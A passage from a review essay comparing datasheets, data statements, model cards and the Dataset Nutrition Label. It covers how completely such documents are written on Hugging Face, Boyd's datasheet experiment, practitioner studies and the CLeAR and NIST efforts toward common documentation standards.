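For *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), Fabris, Messina and colleagues surveyed the datasets that researchers use to study whether algorithms treat groups of people fairly. They wrote a datasheet and a nutrition label for each of the three most popular, but judged that with limited resources they could not do this for the whole collection. For 226 datasets they instead wrote "data briefs", with a short description and a few fixed fields such as sample size and sensitive attributes. They sent the briefs to people who knew the data and received corrections or comments from 79 of them. For a large backlog, a brief is better than no documentation,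 but it has no room for most of what a datasheet covers.

### One general form or one for language

A datasheet has to work for photographs, bank records and poems, so its questions are broad. A company with many kinds of data can therefore teach its staff one form, and a dataset that combines video with speech needs only one datasheet.

Bender and Friedman argue that language datasets need more specific questions. A datasheet has a question about whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, but someone documenting English tweets could answer it fully without mentioning dialect. A data statement must identify the language variety with a standard code, such as en-US, and describe it in words. It also includes the annotators' native languages, whereas a datasheet records who collected the data and what they were paid. A datasheet for the hate-speech tweets could easily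 have omitted that most of the expert annotators were native speakers of Danish.

Data statements and datasheets have since become more alike. Later versions of the data statement added some of the datasheet's topics, such as maintenance, and Gebru and colleagues never meant the datasheet's questions to be compulsory or complete. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether to start from a general form or a field-specific one, and a general form with a supplement for each field would address most of the concerns on both sides.

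A harder problem is how strictly to standardise any form. Bender and Friedman imagined a future in which the main professional association for language technology made data statements compulsory, with strict rules for completing each field. In this scenario, the association rejects submissions without review if the data statement is missing or inadequate, and the number of papers from under-represented regions falls as a result. Other researchers stop making new datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman therefore wanted data statements in wide use, with mentoring available, before anyone set a standard.

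NeurIPS has since made a related form of documentation compulsory. In a survey of authors accepted to its 2025 datasets track, cited by Arda and colleagues, 16% reported trouble with their submission, mainly with hosting the data and generating Croissant files. The survey covered only accepted authors, so it can't show whether the requirements kept others out.

### General description or warnings tied to a use

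Chmielinski and colleagues designed the 2020 Label's alerts to show users which flaws matter for their project. With a general description, readers have to work this out themselves. For example, if a description says that a language detector was trained on edited US and British text, someone who plans to use it on Nigerian tweets will see the problem only if they realise that the tweets differ from that text.

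The same case also shows the weakness of alerts, which cover only the uses someone thought to list. In Bender and Friedman's example, the US developers of the disease-tracking software would probably not have listed "monitoring tweets in Abuja" as a use of the language detector's training data, so no alert would have appeared. A plain description of the text could still have helped the Nigerian hospital. Gebru and colleagues likewise accept that creators cannot anticipate every use, although their datasheet includes a question about tasks to avoid.

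The absence of an alert can also mislead users, who may conclude that a dataset is safe for a use nobody has examined. Chmielinski and colleagues thought people might misuse future versions of the Label to "ethics-wash" a dataset with known problems.

Model cards take a middle course. Mitchell and colleagues modelled their section on out-of-scope uses partly on warning labels for food and toys, which makes the card similar to the Label in this respect. One of their sample warnings, "for use on black-and-white images only", describes a limit of the model itself, so it applies even to projects the developers never thought of. Warnings of this kind are probably the safest default, with alerts for specific uses added where specialists have studied those uses.

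### A datasheet and a label for the same data

Adult was the most popular dataset in Fabris and colleagues' survey, appearing in 118 of the articles they examined. It contains records of 48,842 people from a US government survey in March 1994, and the usual task is to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

According to the datasheet, the original survey used a sample designed to represent the US population, but the person who extracted Adult kept only people over 16 who worked at least one hour a week and had an income above $100. The datasheet also reports that the Census Bureau recorded very large capital gains as $99,999 to keep people from being identified. It warns that nobody knows the precise definition of the "fnlwgt" column, which government statisticians used to scale the sample up to the population, so it would be odd to train a model on it.

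Fabris and colleagues describe the nutrition label as a numerical format that shows how each variable's values are distributed and how variables occur together. It is much better than a datasheet for seeing at a glance how income varies with sex or education. A chart of capital gains would reveal any bunching at $99,999, but the reader would need the datasheet to learn that the Census Bureau caused it. The label would also plot "fnlwgt" in the same way as age.

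Neither format would necessarily expose one of Adult's worst problems, its arbitrary $50,000 income cut-off. Fabris and colleagues cite later research showing that a model's accuracy and fairness depend heavily on where the cut-off is set. Adult records only whether each person's income is above $50,000, so no statistic computed from it can show how a model would perform with a $40,000 cut-off. A datasheet could include a warning about this, but only if its writer knew about the problem.

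German Credit, a set of loan records from the 1970s, shows how a dataset's statistics can reveal some errors in its documentation. The original documentation gave wrong meanings for several codes. One code that supposedly identified people of a single sex in fact covered single men as well as women who were married, separated or divorced. Researchers used it to study sex discrimination for years, even after a corrected version came out in 2019. A datasheet copied from the old documentation would have repeated the mistake, and a chart would have shown an accurate count under the wrong name. But another error reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers at a bank in southern Germany appeared to be German. Anyone who saw that figure on a label would have had good reason to distrust the documentation.

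### How other scholars compare the formats

Fabris and colleagues contrast the "quantitative" Label with qualitative datasheets and data statements. This fairly describes the 2018 Label, which they cite, but not the 2020 version, which is mainly written. Arda and colleagues instead group the Label with datasheets, data statements and model cards as formats that largely produce prose, which fits the 2020 Label much better than the 2018 one. The Label's place in the dispute over automation therefore depends on which version is being compared.

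*What is a Data Document?* (2025) compares the goals, physical form and adoption of four prominent frameworks for documenting AI datasets. It takes the view of information science, which has a long history of describing research data. It finds some common features but different goals and constraints, which is consistent with the disputes above. It also observes that AI researchers' work on documentation has overlapped little with information science, and suggests ways that information science might learn from the AI frameworks. Because it is about datasets, its findings do not carry over directly to model cards.

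In *The landscape of data and AI documentation approaches* (2023), Micheli, Hupont and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre started from six influential papers, reviewed more than 2,200 others and selected 36 documentation approaches. They assessed how well these approaches served the aims of European regulation, which technologies and industries they covered, and whether they met the needs of different groups of readers.

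Micheli and colleagues found that the approaches paid too little attention to the sharing and reuse of data, and to very large systems such as those run by online platforms. They also wanted documentation to cover whole AI systems as well as data and algorithms. This criticism applies to all four 2018 proposals. A hospital, for example, buys a complete product that may contain several models trained on different datasets, and a good document for each part does not explain how the parts behave together. Micheli and colleagues assessed the approaches against draft rules because the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation.

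No published study appears to have compared all four formats with users. Fabris and colleagues documented the same datasets in two of the formats but did not ask readers to choose data with them, and experiments on a single format cannot show which works best. Researchers could test this directly by giving data scientists the same task and the same flawed datasets, varying only the document, and recording who noticed the flaws and who chose suitable data. Such a study is feasible, since the researchers who developed the privacy label that Holland and colleagues took as a precedent compared it with other formats.

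## Whether the documents are written, read and useful

Researchers have mostly studied these formats one at a time, by checking how fully people fill them in and, less often, by watching people use them. Recent counts come mainly from Hugging Face, so they cover model cards and dataset cards. Nobody appears to have counted published nutrition labels or data statements. The closest figures are the about 120 Labels that users submitted in 2024 and the 29 datasets covered at the 2020 workshop on data statements. Evidence about cards therefore applies to nutrition labels and data statements only by analogy.

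### How complete the cards are

Many models on Hugging Face have no model card. *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation* (Bajcsy and Keyrouz, 2026) counted 2,305,649 models on the site on 22 December 2025, of which 753,881 (33%) had no README, the file that holds the model card. Having a README does not guarantee a description of the model, since fourteen of the files contained the model's numerical coefficients instead.

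Cards are much more common among the most downloaded models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields about safety. But the researchers looked for safety information by searching for keywords, which can show that a card mentions a risk but not that it explains the risk well. They found that safety sections often relied on general disclaimers, such as a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", without explaining how the developers had tested the model or when it failed.

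*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) rated 100 Hugging Face model cards by topic. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation and about 60% mentioned bias and fairness, often superficially. Only about 20% covered interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a model produces a given output.

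It is hard to tell whether cards have improved. Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of them in 2024. In *Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation*, a review for the US nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, Winecoff and Bogen (2024) reported that fewer than 30% of model cards contained evaluation results. Mamirov and colleagues' figure is more than 90%, but they chose a small and varied sample and counted a topic as present even if the card barely mentioned it.

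Dataset cards seem to be more complete than model cards. Zhang, Sattari and colleagues (2026), in *AdaQE-CG*, collected 123,013 model cards and 6,481 data cards from Hugging Face in August 2025 and used a language model to sort their text into standard fields. The difference in completeness was significant, although the data cards had critical gaps in the fields on responsible AI. Every model and dataset in the collection was linked to a research paper, so the results may overstate how complete cards are across the whole site.

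More popular models and datasets had more complete cards in this collection, as earlier analyses of the site had found. Chae and colleagues found no such pattern among the 500 models they studied, where downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much a card covered governance. The two results are compatible because they looked only at the most popular models. Almost all of these have some documentation, and its depth depends more on the developer's habits than on popularity. For example, cards from Meta and Google contained more safety terms than those for the Qwen models.

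Bajcsy and Keyrouz also counted the words that each card shares with a draft documentation standard. This count correlated weakly with downloads among ordinary models (0.33), and the correlation was close to zero among the most popular. The result deserves little weight because, by the same word counts, "available" and "base" never occur in any of the 1.58 million README files. That is hard to believe and suggests a text-processing error.

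Some of the gaps may come from the form itself. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) compared ten model cards with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. All ten cards explained the quality of the data, the process or the results, but none explained how the developers protected the privacy of people in the data. Four of the five cards that earlier studies had praised assessed the risks of using the model, but only two of the other five, which belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025, did.

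Puhlfürß and colleagues suggest that the original model card is partly responsible, because it puts "ethical considerations" at the end and leaves the term vague. Model cards would probably be better if they spread the ethical questions across the other sections, as Gebru and colleagues did with datasheets.

Carefully completed documents can be useful. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, searched ten model cards and ten datasheets, chosen as likely good examples, for information that software engineers could turn into requirements, such as what a system must do and what its limits are. On average, 83% of the sentences in the model cards and 88% of those in the datasheets were relevant. The datasheets averaged about 99 sentences and the model cards 40.

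Peng and colleagues also found that the documents were repetitive and mixed broad statements with fine technical detail. For instance, the datasheet for a collection of chest X-rays made the same point about radiologists' labels in several places. The researchers defined relevance broadly and deliberately chose good examples, so the study shows what the formats can hold, not what a typical card contains.

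### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Even a complete document is of little use unless it changes what somebody does. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed ways of documenting AI and found that only eight came with empirical evidence to guide their design, use or evaluation. Most designers had demonstrated their format by filling it in themselves, which is weak support because they understand and care about it more than most of the people who will have to complete it. Winecoff and Bogen also reviewed 21 empirical studies, which gave mixed support for the claimed benefits.

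The most direct test of a datasheet is an experiment in Karen Boyd's *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (2020). Boyd asked 23 people who worked with machine learning or were studying it to plan a project for a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces, and later to recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. Everyone received 171 photographs, of which about 71% showed men and 89% showed people who appeared white. Boyd also gave 11 randomly chosen participants a datasheet. It disclosed that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white, and that the people shown had not necessarily agreed to publication.

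Participants spoke their thoughts aloud for about 25 minutes. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with general questions about their plan and ending with a direct question about ethical or legal issues. The table shows when each person first raised an ethical issue.

| First mention of an ethical issue | With a datasheet | Without a datasheet |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted, while working | 7 | 4 |
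| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 12 |

In the datasheet group, 64% of people noticed problems unprompted, compared with 33% in the other group. But the groups were small, and if datasheets made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 22% of the time (Fisher's exact test). The one person who never raised an issue had a datasheet but did not read it.

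Participants' comments as they read are stronger evidence that the datasheet had an effect. Four raised their first issue while reading it. Another dismissed the questions about confidentiality and identifying people as irrelevant to the task, then read the datasheet's answer that nobody had analysed the dataset's impact on the people in it. "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," the participant said, and began to think beyond the technical job.

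The experiment also shows that a simple question can prompt people to think about ethics. By the end of the interview, all 12 people without a datasheet had raised an ethical issue. A manager might get much of the benefit of a datasheet by asking every team "what could go wrong here, and for whom?", although a team without a datasheet would have less information for its answer. A datasheet can also reassure people too easily. One participant took its existence as a sign that somebody had already raised some of the concerns, but still read it critically.

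Noticing a problem did not reliably lead to a solution. According to Winecoff and Bogen's account of the experiment, participants had difficulty forming a plan of action whether or not they had a datasheet. This is a reasonable argument for giving remedies alongside alerts, as the 2020 Label does, but nobody appears to have run the equivalent experiment with a Label.

Winecoff and Bogen describe a study in which people without technical training used documentation to assess a model's risks, and a significant proportion failed to identify the model's basic purpose. In other studies, many AI practitioners only skimmed a document before asking for a meeting, and user experience designers often preferred to talk to the data scientists. A short document can work well as preparation for such a conversation, but it is less helpful to someone who downloads a model from a stranger and has nobody to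 ask.

### Whether writing makes creators think

Evidence from practitioners suggests that writing a datasheet by hand does not guarantee the reflection Gebru and colleagues hoped for. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 people at a large technology company to each answer the full list of datasheet questions for a dataset they had recently worked with, then interviewed them about the exercise.

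The participants thought documentation was useful, particularly for finding datasets and getting to know them. But they did not connect the questions with responsible AI, even though some of the questions are about consent, pay and demographic groups. They prioritized whether the company had approved a dataset for a purpose over whether anyone should use it for that purpose. They also had trouble imagining what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know, and usually did not ask colleagues for help when they could not answer a question.

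Heger and colleagues warn against treating their study as an evaluation of datasheets. Two of them, Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan, helped write the original proposal. The researchers supplied the questions in a single Word file, without guidance on when to answer each one, and participants described data they had already used rather than planning a new collection. Still, many companies would probably use the form this way, as a task to finish at the end of a project. Heger and colleagues recommend more explicit prompts for reflection and clearer guidance on how features of a dataset lead to harm. Their participants wanted as much automation as possible.

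Employers can make reflection less likely. Winecoff and Bogen found that companies seldom reward documentation unless a regulator or client requires it, and that the people who write it often don't benefit from it. Writers under pressure sometimes copy text from an earlier project, even when it describes a different system. In a more encouraging study of Wikipedia communities, Shen and colleagues had people with different interests discuss a model's trade-offs as part of documenting it. They found that this led to better-informed decisions about the model's design and use, though the discussion may well have contributed more than the document.

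### Relying on the writer's honesty

All four formats depend mainly on what their writers choose to disclose. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creators' integrity, and the Label's team has named "ethics-washing" as a possible misuse of its format.

Honest people also leave information out of these documents. Winecoff and Bogen report that some practitioners feel unqualified to speculate about harms, while others fear that a list of known risks will make readers think the rest of the system is safe. Developers may also worry that a written admission could cause legal or public relations trouble if it reached outsiders. This last worry is the hardest to address with a better form, because a more precise question about harm makes a candid answer riskier for the company.

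One remedy is to involve people from outside the project. The SLICE-3D Label received more outside scrutiny than a typical model card, but the dataset was public and its curators answered questions. Reviewers of a proprietary dataset may have to rely on what its owner tells them.

Software can at least check for omissions cheaply. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches public sources for a model's documentation and has three language models vote on how fully it covers each topic. Scoring 50 models cost less than $3. The largest gap in the documentation was in evaluations of deceptive behaviour, where the models together lost 148 of 200 possible points. The sample included vision models, for which some of the topics may matter less.

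A public score of this kind could embarrass a developer into writing more, but it measures only whether a claim exists. Someone with access to the data or model still has to check whether the claim is true. The best defence of self-reporting is that it gives that person a specific claim to check, which they wouldn't have if the company published nothing. For example, if a model card reports an error rate for older men, an auditor can repeat the test.

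### Data workers and power

According to Heger and colleagues' summary, Milagros Miceli and colleagues object that documentation focused on bias in image datasets leaves out data workers and the power that others hold over them. Miceli's group wants documents to expose the unequal relationship between the people who commission a dataset and those who label it. They also want creators to question the assumptions behind labels such as race and gender, and to acknowledge that "ground truth" is often subjective.

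The objection is reasonable because labellers usually work within categories somebody else chose. Suppose a client tells workers to sort faces into four races. A document that reports the workers' backgrounds could lead readers to blame them for poor labels, even though the client's instructions allowed no better ones. The first data statement schema covers annotators' backgrounds but has no separate element for who wrote the instructions or whether annotators could challenge them.

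The datasheet's questions about funding and pay partly address this. Adding questions about the annotators' instructions and how the team settled disagreements would be easy, but a company might not answer candidly. In an ethnographic study that Winecoff and Bogen describe, business demands largely determined how an organisation documented its data. Its practitioners recognised that social identities are complex, but the organisation still represented them reductively, such as by treating races as mutually exclusive categories.

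In the collection that Zhang and colleagues assembled for *AdaQE-CG*, data cards for datasets with crowdsourced annotation also tended to be less complete (a correlation of −0.384). Zhang and colleagues suggest that the likely reasons are coordination difficulties and a lack of central oversight. The correlation is with the completeness of the whole card, so it does not show that creators omitted facts about the workers in particular.

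### Cost and the search for a common standard

Developers who write documentation organise it in very different ways. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they studied. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and licences under eight. A person comparing two cards can usually tell that "how to use" and "usage" mean the same thing, but searching thousands of cards requires more consistent names. Mamirov and colleagues propose adding 20 to 30 essential fields to the existing formats, because a wholly new framework would add another format.

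Making documentation compulsory would probably bring more consistency, but also place the heaviest burden on people with the least help. Bender and Friedman warn of this by imagining a rule that requires data statements. Their scenario isn't evidence, but writers do need time, knowledge of the form and sometimes information that nobody kept.

*The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski et al., 2024) nevertheless calls for mandatory documentation whenever people create, use or sell datasets, models and AI systems. People from all four efforts helped write it: Chmielinski and Sarah Newman from the Label, Vaughan from datasheets, Angelina McMillan-Major from data statements and Mitchell from model cards. They agreed on four principles rather than merging the formats into one. Documentation should be comparable, legible, actionable and robust, where "robust" means that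 somebody keeps it up to date.

Much of the CLeAR framework concerns conflicts between these aims. Comparable documents need common fields, such as intended use, but different systems also need different information. A tool that looks for cancer in medical images should probably report the share of cancers it finds, because missing one can do serious harm, while overall accuracy may be enough for a spam filter. More detail helps an expert but can confuse a general reader, so the framework suggests separate versions for different audiences, though each extra version takes time to write and maintain.

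The conflict between disclosure and secrecy is harder to settle. Chmielinski and colleagues would let owners redact personal information, trade secrets and details that could weaken security, and let regulators decide what owners must reveal. This is realistic, but it allows a company to withhold some of the facts outsiders would most want to check. Chmielinski and colleagues also call for money, staff time and support from senior managers, which answers part of Bender and Friedman's concern. A fair mandate could go further by starting with companies that sell AI products and giving small research groups templates and mentoring before it applied to them.

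A formal standard is also in preparation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a "zero draft", an early text for others to develop, with one template for datasets and another for models. NIST plans to pass it to the International Organization for Standardization. Bajcsy and Keyrouz used the September 2025 version of the draft in their April 2026 study.

Bajcsy and Keyrouz worry that standards written through workshops will lag behind the technology. They propose regularly comparing the templates with the cards that developers publish on Hugging Face, and having people review any changes. This would help NIST add new technical terms quickly. However, Bajcsy and Keyrouz treat common practice as best practice, and developers commonly write little about safety, fairness and privacy. The reviewers would have to keep questions on these subjects in the standard even when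 most published cards don't cover them.
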